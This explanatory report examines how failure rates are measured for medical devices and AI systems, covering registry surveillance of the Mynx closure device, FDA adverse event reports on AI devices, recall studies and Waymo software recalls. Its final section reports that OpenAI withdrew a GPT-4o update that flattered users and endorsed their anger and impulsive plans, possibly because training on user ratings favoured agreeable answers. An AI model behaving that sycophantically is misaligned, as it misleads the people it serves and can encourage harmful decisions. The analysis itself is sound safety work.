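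When their own analysis included the records from July 2009 onwards, the alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the first study. Cardiologists used Mynx in 24,949 registry patients in the year between the two alerts. At the observed difference of 0.47 percentage points in complication rates, about 117 of them had a complication they would have avoided with another device.

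Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert would have avoided many more complications, between 952 and 1,035. This seems too high. The whole extended study included 109,857 Mynx recipients, and applying the same difference to all of them gives only about 516 extra complications. The published range is close to the total number of complications expected in Mynx recipients after the alert, including those that would have happened with any device.

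### Hidden differences, missing entries and early discharge

Matching can balance only the variables that the registry records. According to the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017), Resar and Weisfeldt suggested that doctors may have chosen Mynx for arteries that looked harder to close, and that some complications may reflect inexperience with the device. The registry did not record exactly where the needle entered the artery, and the 15 variables leave out the width of the sheath, the tube that holds the artery open. In one study of MynxGrip, the device's excess bleeding was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for sheath size, age and kidney failure.

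A hidden factor could produce a relative risk of 1.59 between two equally safe devices if, for example, it were 2.6 times as common among Mynx recipients and also multiplied the risk of complications by 2.6. If one of these figures were lower, the other would have to be higher. An imbalance that large seems unlikely after matching on 15 variables, but a weaker factor could explain part of the excess. *Femoral Artery Closure Devices vs Manual Compression During Cardiac Catheterization and Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* found more haematomas after PCI with Mynx than with two competing devices, Angio-Seal and Perclose, which gives some independent support for a real difference.

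Sequential tests do not correct for this kind of bias, and more data can make the problem worse. With 73,124 pairs, a difference of about 0.1 percentage points is enough to trigger an alert, whether it comes from the device or from the choice of patients. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance using observational data* therefore treats bias as needing a separate correction.

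The results also depend on what hospital staff enter. When a yes-or-no item about a patient's health was missing, the researchers assumed the patient did not have the condition, so the program can match a sick patient as if they were healthy. Staff may also fail to record complications. If they recorded 80% of complications for every device, the true rates would be about 1.5% and 0.9%, but the relative risk would still be 1.59. The comparison between devices is therefore more reliable than either rate alone, if hospitals record complications equally well for all the devices.

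Finally, the registry's follow-up ended when the patient left hospital, so a complication that appeared at home a week later did not count. The joint registries, by contrast, link an implant to a revision many years afterwards. Such short follow-up would make the method useless for devices that fail slowly. The *ICD Registry DELTA Active Surveillance Pilot Study*, from NESTcc, a US centre that coordinates research on device safety, describes a project to test DELTA on the leads of implanted defibrillators. The project combines propensity matching with survival analysis, the family of methods that includes Kaplan–Meier.

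Public health researchers use similar methods for vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested each month whether certain illnesses were more common after vaccination than they usually are in the population. This comparison does not need a matched group, but it is reliable only if the usual rates are still accurate. For devices, hospitals' electronic health records are another possible source of data. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* extracted pain, complications, and the implant's manufacturer and model from patients' records, because registries are voluntary and often lack these details.

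## The FDA's adverse event database and AI medical devices

Unlike the heart registry, MAUDE records a failure only after someone notices it, suspects the device and decides the event is serious enough to report. But Babic and colleagues describe it as the FDA's central tool for tracking AI devices on the market, so it is the obvious place to look for those devices' failure rates.

### Who must report, and when

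Under the US reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, whom a hospital must notify depends on the outcome for the patient. Suppose a program that reads brain scans misses a bleed and the patient dies. If hospital staff learn that the program may have contributed to the death, the hospital has ten working days to notify both the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital normally notifies only the manufacturer. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage.

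The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of either event to report it to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to protect the public from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. According to the FDA, importers must report deaths and serious injuries to both the agency and the manufacturer, but malfunctions only to the manufacturer.

A malfunction is a device's failure to perform as intended, and the manufacturer must report it only if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This condition brings near misses to the FDA's attention and keeps out minor faults. For example, MAUDE holds two reports that the WAVE Clinical Platform, which hospital staff use to monitor patients' heart rates remotely, failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient suffered severe harm, but a repeat might have caused it. Without the condition, manufacturers would also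 have to report trivial faults such as cracked casings, and the agency already receives over two million device reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

The definition is hard to apply to AI. A program with a known sensitivity of 90% should miss about one bleed in ten, so a single miss does not show that it failed to perform as intended. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about programs that give probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but a doctor who reports on one patient at a time cannot see this.

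One event can also produce several records. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report it, the FDA's files will contain four records of it.

### The change of database in 2026

The FDA's new Adverse Event Monitoring System opened with reports on drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and moving device reports into it took longer than the agency had planned. FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* gives 27 July as the switchover date for device reporting, after a shutdown of almost five days. In mid-August, *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as updated monthly.

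The new system makes reports easier to search but does not change what companies must report, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in its briefing *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026). If the device section works like the one for drugs, users will be able to sort reports and draw graphs, which MAUDE does not allow. They will also be able to see device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last ten years. The firm warns clients that outsiders may misread the data, which seems likely because a graph of reports by product looks like a comparison of failure rates.

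A graph of records over time would be just as misleading. The FDA's files contain 304,407 device records for 2010 and 2,888,001 for 2025, but that increase doesn't show that devices became nine times as dangerous.

### The 943 reports on AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. They grouped the reports by product code, the three-letter label that the FDA gives each type of device.

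| Product | Malfunctions | Injuries | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioMérieux microbe identification system | 316 | 3 | 0 | 319 |
| Dario blood glucose monitor | 231 | 42 | 2 | 275 |
| HeartFlow Analysis | 94 | 7 | 0 | 101 |
| 17 other product codes | 216 | 32 | 0 | 248 |
| Total | 857 | 84 | 2 | 943 |

About 91% of the reports on AI devices describe malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Most reports on the bioMérieux system, a laboratory instrument, describe a misidentified microbe. This mistake can be fatal if the patient then receives the wrong drug, but the reports rarely show how serious the consequences were. The Dario reports are mainly about wrong blood sugar readings.

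The paper states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its own breakdown does not support the 98% figure. The four largest product codes hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and four devices cannot have more reports than the four largest codes. The reports are still highly concentrated, with the top two products accounting for 594 of them.

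Babic and colleagues do not conclude that these two products are worse than the rest. Nobody knows how often people used them, and their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. A company's count can depend heavily on how hard it looks for adverse events, even if its devices stay the same. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), when researchers criticised Becton Dickinson, a large device maker, for late reports, the company replied that it had found the events by reviewing two million old service records after an inspection.

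Both recorded deaths were of people who used the Dario monitor. In one case, a woman phoned the company to say that her husband had died, and the death later proved unrelated to the monitor. In the other, the caller mentioned the user's many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved. Under the FDA's instructions, an event counts as a death only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have contributed to it. Both reports therefore appear to be misclassified, and nobody attributed any death in the sample to an AI device.

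Some of the malfunction and injury classifications are also doubtful. One Dario user had taken a reading with an expired cartridge of test strips. In January 2019 a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, which assesses blood flow in the heart's arteries, and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result was wrong, and HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst. Babic and colleagues think that "injury" was the wrong category because the software was not at fault. But the regulation lists user error among the reportable causes, and the patient still received a wrong result. The event should count towards the failure rate of the whole service, but not that of the algorithm.

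Sorting out such cases takes information that is often missing. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, compared with 90% of reports on devices in general. This is probably mostly because the location field is in a part of the form meant for hospitals and importers, and these reports seem to come from manufacturers. The date of the event is missing from 32% of the AI reports and 22% of all device reports, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30% and 13%. The paper also reports that 73% do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, but its counts add up to 65%. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps later. In one report, Dario noted that the user had refused to help it investigate.

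### Whether the AI was responsible

A report about an AI device may describe a problem unrelated to the AI, such as a monitor's flat battery. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices to see how many described a problem with the AI. They judged that 108 (25%) potentially did, 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell, and 173 did not seem to involve the AI. The share of AI-related reports could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, and this range does not account for failures that went unreported.

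An earlier study, *More than algorithms* by Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), classified the causes of 266 events reported between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. In such cases the algorithm may work as designed and still give a wrong answer because the image or reading it received was poor. Problems with the device accounted for 93% of events and problems with how people used it for 7%, but the use problems were about four times as likely to have caused harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% interval 2.5 to 7).

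This last figure calls for caution because it rests on about 19 use problems and because people have little reason to report misuse that does no harm. If they mostly report misuse that ends in harm, misuse will look more dangerous than it is. The finding is good evidence that misuse can hurt patients, but it does not show how often this happens.

Babic and colleagues later gathered more than twice as many reports as either study and reached similar conclusions about human error. They found that many events in the malfunction category were really mistakes by technicians or analysts, which MAUDE has no field for tracking. Such findings depend heavily on which products are in the sample. Almost two-thirds of these reports came from a laboratory instrument and a glucose monitor, so the overall mix of causes is weak evidence about programs that read scans.

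Other countries' records are harder to search. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to compare reports from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. The Australian database has no search term for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and read through the results. For the United Kingdom, they had to use manufacturers' safety notices instead of individual reports. They expected especially few reports of indirect harm, such as when an AI's wrong output leads a doctor to a wrong decision.

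Better codes for device problems would help, because reporters now choose from an international list that is not built around AI. In the FDA's data for June to October 2026, the most common code was for an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or reading, with 250,506 uses. Reporters could use it for both a glucose strip that reads too low and a program that misses a fracture. None of the hundred or so most common codes refers to AI, and reporters chose the code for "no appropriate term available" 13,293 times.

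A coding guide from IMDRF (2026) includes AI software that fails on a chest X-ray among its 20 worked examples, which should at least help reporters code such cases more consistently. But according to release notes from IMDRF (2026), that year's revision of the codes reworded 43 device-problem terms and added no new ones.

### How many events go unreported

The best-known estimates of underreporting are for drugs. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports with the number of reactions estimated from other sources. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% went unreported, so 2% to 18% were reported. At those rates, 100 reports could represent about 560 reactions or 5,000. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often, since the hospital studies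 that looked at them had a median of 95% unreported.

The classic figure for devices comes from *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), a report by the US General Accounting Office, as GAO was then called. It found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were even less likely to be reported. This figure predates a 1990 law that made reporting compulsory for hospitals. However, the Inspector General's estimate of 0.5%, which the editorial on Mynx cited, suggests that the fraction may have stayed very low.

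None of these estimates comes from AI devices, and applying them to AI gives a range too wide to use. The 943 reports would imply about 5,200 events if 18% of events were reported, and about 94,000 if 1% were. Both totals would also leave out silent failures, because the studies could count only events that someone had recognised. Capture–recapture estimates missing cases from the overlap between separate lists. It could narrow the range for recognised failures, but it needs a second source of reports.

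Manufacturers also file many reports late. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* summarises a study in The BMJ of more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them after the 30-day limit, and two-thirds of these came more than six months after the company learned of the event. A further 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. A sudden rise in reports may therefore reflect failures from the previous year.

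MAUDE also omits some events that were reported to the FDA. From 1997 to 2019, the agency let some manufacturers summarise many events together, outside the database, instead of filing a separate report for each. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017 alone. The public files contain 938,709 device records for that year, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed roughly a third of the events manufacturers reported.

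The FDA formally ended that programme in June 2019 but continued to allow summaries through individual exemptions that it did not make public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), an article for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes a November 2026 study in The BMJ that found device makers had increasingly relied on these summaries. In 57% of the summaries, the manufacturer described an adverse event without an identified device or use problem, and in 38% it selected "insufficient information" for the device problem.

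A further 11% wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which caused an undercount of nearly 12,000 events. The study therefore shows that analysts would get too low a total even if they added up MAUDE's field for the number of events in each report instead of counting reports. This undercount is small beside two million reports a year, and it covers only events that companies had already reported, so it doesn't indicate how many never reached the FDA.

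### Comparing the mix of reports

Analysts can still learn something from the reports without a denominator. Disproportionality analysis compares the mix of reports on one product with the mix on others. If injuries make up an unusually large share of the reports on a product, analysts treat this as a signal and investigate.

As an example, the table uses counts from Babic and colleagues to divide the 943 reports by product and by whether the manufacturer classified the event as an injury.

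| | Injury | Malfunction or death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario monitor | a = 42 | b = 233 | 275 |
| All other AI devices | c = 42 | d = 626 | 668 |

Injuries make up 15.3% of the Dario reports and 6.3% of the others. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio, which is 2.4. Many analysts prefer the reporting odds ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d) = (42/233) / (42/626) = 2.7

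The logarithm of this ratio has a standard error of √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), or 0.23 here, which gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 4.2 for the ratio. A common rule for drugs, from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), requires at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The Dario monitor meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared of about 19.

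But the signal depends on the comparison group. Almost half of the other reports concern the bioMérieux instrument, a laboratory device that never touches patients and has only three recorded injuries. Without it, the other AI devices have 39 injuries in 349 reports, or 11.2%. The reporting odds ratio falls to 1.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.3, and the signal disappears. Most of the original difference came from comparing a product that patients use at home with a laboratory instrument.

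The method needs no denominator because exposure cancels out. If the reporting fraction is the same for both types of event, then, apart from chance:

a/b = (exposure × injury rate × reporting fraction) / (exposure × rate of other events × reporting fraction) = injury rate / rate of other events

For the same reason, the method cannot produce a failure rate. Suppose one device causes an injury in 1 of every 100 uses and some other reportable event in 1 of every 20. A second device causes an injury in 1 of every 10,000 uses and another reportable event in 1 of every 2,000. The ratio of injuries to other events is one to five in both cases, so the method gives the same result for both devices, even though the first causes injuries 100 times as often.

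A product's reporting odds ratio can rise even when the product improves. If Dario halved its malfunctions and its injuries stayed the same, its ratio would double to 5.4. The cancellation also fails when publicity affects one type of report more than another. For instance, after a lawsuit over injuries from one product, people may start to report its injuries but not its other faults.

### The case for keeping voluntary and compulsory reports

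Passive reporting is cheap for the regulator. The FDA says that its seven old databases, which covered drugs and food as well as devices, processed about 6 million reports a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 per report. This excludes what companies spend on investigating and filing. The annual running cost is about the same as that of 17 studies of the kind the FDA can order manufacturers to do after approval, at their median cost of $2.16 million each.

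Reports also cover a far wider range of products and problems than registries do. To monitor Mynx, researchers had to choose one device, a comparison group and a list of complications in advance, whereas a report can describe anything that a user or manufacturer notices. A registry of heart monitors that recorded only deaths and complications could easily have missed the WAVE alerts that went to the wrong people, because no patient was seriously harmed.

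Single reports are also valuable because every hospital that runs the same version of the software has the same code, so one well-described failure may reveal a fault that affects them all. The manufacturer can then correct the fault or recall the product before anyone knows how often it occurs. Reports are much less useful for detecting a slow decline in accuracy.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial that takes a similar view of devices in general. The editorial calls MAUDE a "useful adjunct" to active surveillance and describes data from routine care as essential.

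Babic and colleagues propose changes to the reports and to the wider system. Manufacturers of AI devices would send the FDA an update every three months if they had significantly changed the training data, or if the device was being used in a different setting or population. They would also check whether the device gives similar answers for similar patients and how well it performs in different demographic groups. The FDA would recommend performance measures after consulting the industry. To reduce mistakes such as the two Dario deaths, Babic and colleagues suggest having independent investigators examine serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report.

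They also discuss labels, like those on food, that would list the populations on which the developer trained and tested the device. A hospital in California could then see that a tool had been tested only on middle-aged white men in New York, and might check the tool's accuracy before relying on it.

The quarterly updates would come closest to measuring failure, because they could reveal errors that appear only across many patients. Their value would depend on whether manufacturers could compare the device's outputs with the true diagnoses, and many hospitals do not routinely send those diagnoses back. The proposals also do not require manufacturers to report how many times each device was used. This should be easy to count for software that runs on a hospital's network, and including it in the updates would give the FDA the denominator for a failure rate, which MAUDE lacks.

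## Recalls of AI devices and models

Many adverse event reports on AI devices describe something other than a faulty product. A recall is firmer evidence, because it happens only after a company has found a problem and decided to correct it. Researchers can also match recalls to the FDA's public list of AI devices and calculate the share of listed devices that manufacturers have recalled. Published estimates are about 5% or 6%, but these are percentages of products, not of uses.

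### Corrections, removals and the three classes

FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that violates the law and that the agency would otherwise take legal action against. A firm removes a device by taking it elsewhere for repair or destruction, and corrects one by repairing, adjusting, relabeling or inspecting it where it is. FDA can order a recall if a company refuses to start one, but has rarely needed to.

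The agency then classifies the recall by hazard. In class I, there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. In class II, the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm. In class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone. The definitions don't quantify "reasonable" or "remote", so nobody can convert a class into a rate.

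A company can usually correct software without moving the device, and it can install the new version remotely if the device is online. Such an update still counts as a recall if it corrects a violation. When software for Philips heart monitors failed to send alerts, the company told customers how to find the patients whose data might need reprocessing, and nobody had to return a device, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall after Philips heart monitor software failed to send alerts*. Some corrections require a clinic visit, as in a class I recall of Boston Scientific pacemakers, linked to four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, that Reuters (2026) reported. Doctors had to update the software at the clinic, but the pacemakers remained implanted and the company could keep selling them.

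A firm must tell the FDA within ten working days about a correction or removal meant to reduce a risk to health. It only has to keep its own record of a class III action, and it need not report an update that improves performance without reducing a health risk. If a developer retrains a program that missed 12% of fractures and the new version misses 8%, the update is a recall if the developer regards the old miss rate as a health risk, and an ordinary improvement otherwise.

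### Three studies of one list

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the time from authorisation to recall, using a dataset compiled for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list to its recall database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) looked at recalls and adverse events in a slightly older group of devices.

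| | Ren and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 903 | 691 | 950 |
| Authorised by | August 2024 | July 2023 | August 2024 |
| Recalls counted up to | August 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 43 (4.8%) | 40 (5.8%) | 60 (6.3%) |
| Recall events | Not counted | 113 | 182 |

All three teams started from the same FDA list, so their results are not independent estimates. The results differ partly because every device in Lin and colleagues' group had been on the market for at least 15 months when they searched for recalls, whereas some of Ren and colleagues' devices had only just received authorisation.

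Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues. Three more months of follow-up would account for only about eight of these, even at the first-year recall rate in Lee's data, and the 47 extra devices for perhaps another three. The rest probably comes from differences in how the teams matched devices to recall records. Windecker and colleagues divided their devices into "recalled" and "available for clinical use", which is misleading because hospitals can go on using a recalled device while the company corrects it.

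The choice between counting devices and counting events makes a much larger difference. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one recall that covers five models counts as five events. Their 182 events amount to 19 per 100 devices, three times the share of devices recalled. In Lin and colleagues' data, a single product accounts for 27 of the 113 recalls. (Their discussion section gives slightly different totals, of 39 devices and 111 recalls.)

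Some of these recalls don't concern the AI. Lin and colleagues attribute 75% to software issues, such as scans sent to the wrong patient's record, but their list also includes a short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and grease in a scanner that left spots on images of the head. All three datasets are also out of date, since Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 authorised AI devices by December 2025.

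### How soon companies recall AI devices

Lee and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which the joint registries use for implants, to account for differences in how long devices had been on the market. They estimated that 96.6% of devices remain free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. By this estimate, companies recall 8.2% of AI devices within five years, which is higher than every percentage in the table.

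Lee and colleagues also report that 43.4% of recall events came within a year of authorisation, about double the figure for all devices authorised through the 510(k) pathway. In this pathway, the usual US route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical study. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference because many AI devices are recent and their late recalls have not happened yet, which raises the share of early ones. The survival estimates do not have this problem and still show an early peak, with 3.4% of devices recalled in the first year and about 1.6% a year in the next two.

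Ren and colleagues report a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall among the 43 recalled devices. Companies had recalled fewer than one in twenty AI devices, so this median does not show how long a typical device lasts before a recall. It will probably rise as the newer devices age.

### Whether missing clinical evidence predicts a recall

Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study in Ren and colleagues' data, 7.8% of those whose documents stated that there was no study, and 7.2% of those whose documents did not mention one. These groups also differ in other ways, so the researchers fitted a model with more than 30 characteristics:

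probability of recall by time t = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α × e^η)

This is a Weibull model. λ sets the time scale, and α determines whether the hazard, the rate of recall among devices not yet recalled, rises with time (α above 1) or falls (α below 1). η is the sum of the effects of the device's characteristics. A characteristic that adds β to η multiplies the hazard by e^β, its hazard ratio. Because 43 recalls are too few to estimate 30 effects well, the model is Bayesian and starts from the assumption that most effects are close to zero, so an effect stays large only if the data strongly support it.

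Devices whose documents did not mention a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had one. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, was 0.84 to 3.52. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 16% lower hazard to one three and a half times as high, including no difference.

Ren and colleagues nevertheless report an increased likelihood of recall, because they had decided to treat an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1 as evidence of higher risk. The result met this lenient threshold, but its interval includes 1, so under the model there is still a 2.5% to 20% chance that the hazard is lower. In an ordinary model without the assumption of small effects, a characteristic with no effect would meet the threshold in one direction or the other about 40% of the time. The assumption makes such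 false positives less likely, but the finding is still only suggestive.

For example, for a radiology system that combines software with equipment and has no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 5.4% if the documents do not mention one (1.6% to 19.2%). These estimates are uncertain, and their intervals overlap substantially.

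Lee and colleagues found a stronger association, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware. Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware, and its association with recalls was their clearest finding. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of standalone software, with a hazard ratio of 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). If manufacturers of scanners publish fewer clinical studies than software firms, hardware could explain part of Lee and colleagues' result.

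Ren and colleagues also found a recall hazard ratio of 4.28 for devices with a safety notice in Europe but no report in MAUDE. This finding is partly circular because manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective action, so a European notice and a US recall may record the same decision.

### Why a recall rate is not a failure rate

The share of products that companies recall is itself the product of three quantities:

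share recalled = share with a fault × share of those faults detected × share of detected faults handled as a recall

None of these shows how often a product fails in use. If companies recall 5 products out of 100, each of the five might have failed in one use in ten or in one use in ten million. When a firm starts a recall, FDA asks it for nine items, including the number of units produced and the number still in distribution, but not the number of uses. In its form for reporting a correction, *Device Correction/Removal Report for Industry* (2023), FDA asks for the number of complaints, which has the same weaknesses as the counts in MAUDE.

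A company can choose to calculate a failure rate for a recalled device. In 2025 Johnson & Johnson corrected a heart pump controller that sometimes failed to detect the pump, and gave an occurrence rate of 0.02% based on four years of complaints, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA confirms new recall for Johnson & Johnson heart device*. The true rate could be higher, because some failures may not have led to complaints.

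Fault detection varies widely between products. Lin and colleagues found adverse event reports for only 36 of their 691 devices. Companies had recalled 14 of those 36 (39%), compared with 26 of the other 655 (4%). Devices with reports may be worse, or the reports may prompt companies to investigate. Most of the recalled devices (26 of 40) had no matching report. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither MAUDE nor the European notices. Either the companies found those faults in some other way, or the researchers' searches missed the reports.

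As with adverse event reports, a product whose maker monitors it closely can have more recalls than a worse one that nobody checks. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also tend to have more customers to send complaints and more staff to investigate them. Without data on use, Lee and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations.

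The same problem affects attempts to predict recalls. *PROACTIVE-AI* uses Lee and colleagues' dataset to give each device a recall-risk score at the time of authorisation. This score estimates how likely a company is to detect a fault and act on it, so a device whose errors nobody notices could receive a low score.

### Waymo's recall over school buses

Outside medicine, the clearest AI recalls are of driverless cars. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, files its recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

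Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to stop vehicles from blocking buses and other priority traffic. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and afterward it sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting taxi was in the school bus's way and moved the taxi.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction on every affected vehicle. No vehicles still needed the correction when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Before the filing, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had written to ask whether Waymo planned to file a recall for any fix.

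On the form, Waymo put the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect at 100%. This is correct because every vehicle ran the same software, but it does not mean that every vehicle passed a stopped school bus. Waymo listed 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Calculating a rate from the citations would also require knowing how often Waymo vehicles encountered a stopped school bus while the fault was present. Waymo's engineers had studied the rate of these events, and its safety board had compared the problem with human drivers' record, but the filing contains no figures from either analysis.

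Two other Waymo filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), have the same gap.

| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Share with the defect | Events listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | 100% | 16 collisions |
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 100% | 12 citations |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 100% | 13 entries |

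The number of vehicles recalled grew because Waymo's fleet grew. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two more recalls, filed in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 vehicles. The events behind the recalls are not comparable either, since a collision, a citation and a wrong turn into roadworks are different kinds of failure. Waymo completed the software update for gates and chains in December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until May 2025, when it did so to meet its reporting obligations. A count of recalls by year would therefore place that fault in 2025, after the update was complete.

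Waymo can detect faults that most manufacturers would miss, because it owns and monitors every vehicle. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on flooded roads, begins with an incident involving one empty taxi on 20 April 2026. But outsiders played a large part in the school bus case. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of one incident in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The same incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from its bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official who said that bus drivers had reported none of these cases, so a district without cameras might well have missed them.

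The district's count of 20 passes in one city is higher than the 12 citations in the filing, though the district counted from August and some of its cases may have had another cause. The count kept rising after the correction and reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the new software did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

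In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The fleet was growing, so the software may have improved a great deal even if the number of incidents did not fall. Nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many times its vehicles encountered school buses. Waymo publishes the miles its vehicles drive, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates, but miles are a poor denominator for a fault that appears only near a stopped school bus.

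### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Chatbots have no equivalent of these recall rules, but OpenAI took a similar step in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). The update, which reached all users by 25 April, made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered people and endorsed what they told it, including their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

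The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

OpenAI published the dates, the probable causes and the checks that had failed, but did not estimate how many replies were sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so exposure was clearly large, but the company did not say how many conversations took place while the update was live. Counting failures would also require a rule for when an agreeable reply becomes sycophantic.

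User feedback could not have revealed the failure rate. OpenAI thought one cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If people like being flattered, a worse model may receive better ratings and fewer complaints. To estimate the rate, OpenAI would have had to grade a random sample of conversations from those days, including many in which the user was happy.

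## Imaging AI in hospitals: the Assess-AI registry

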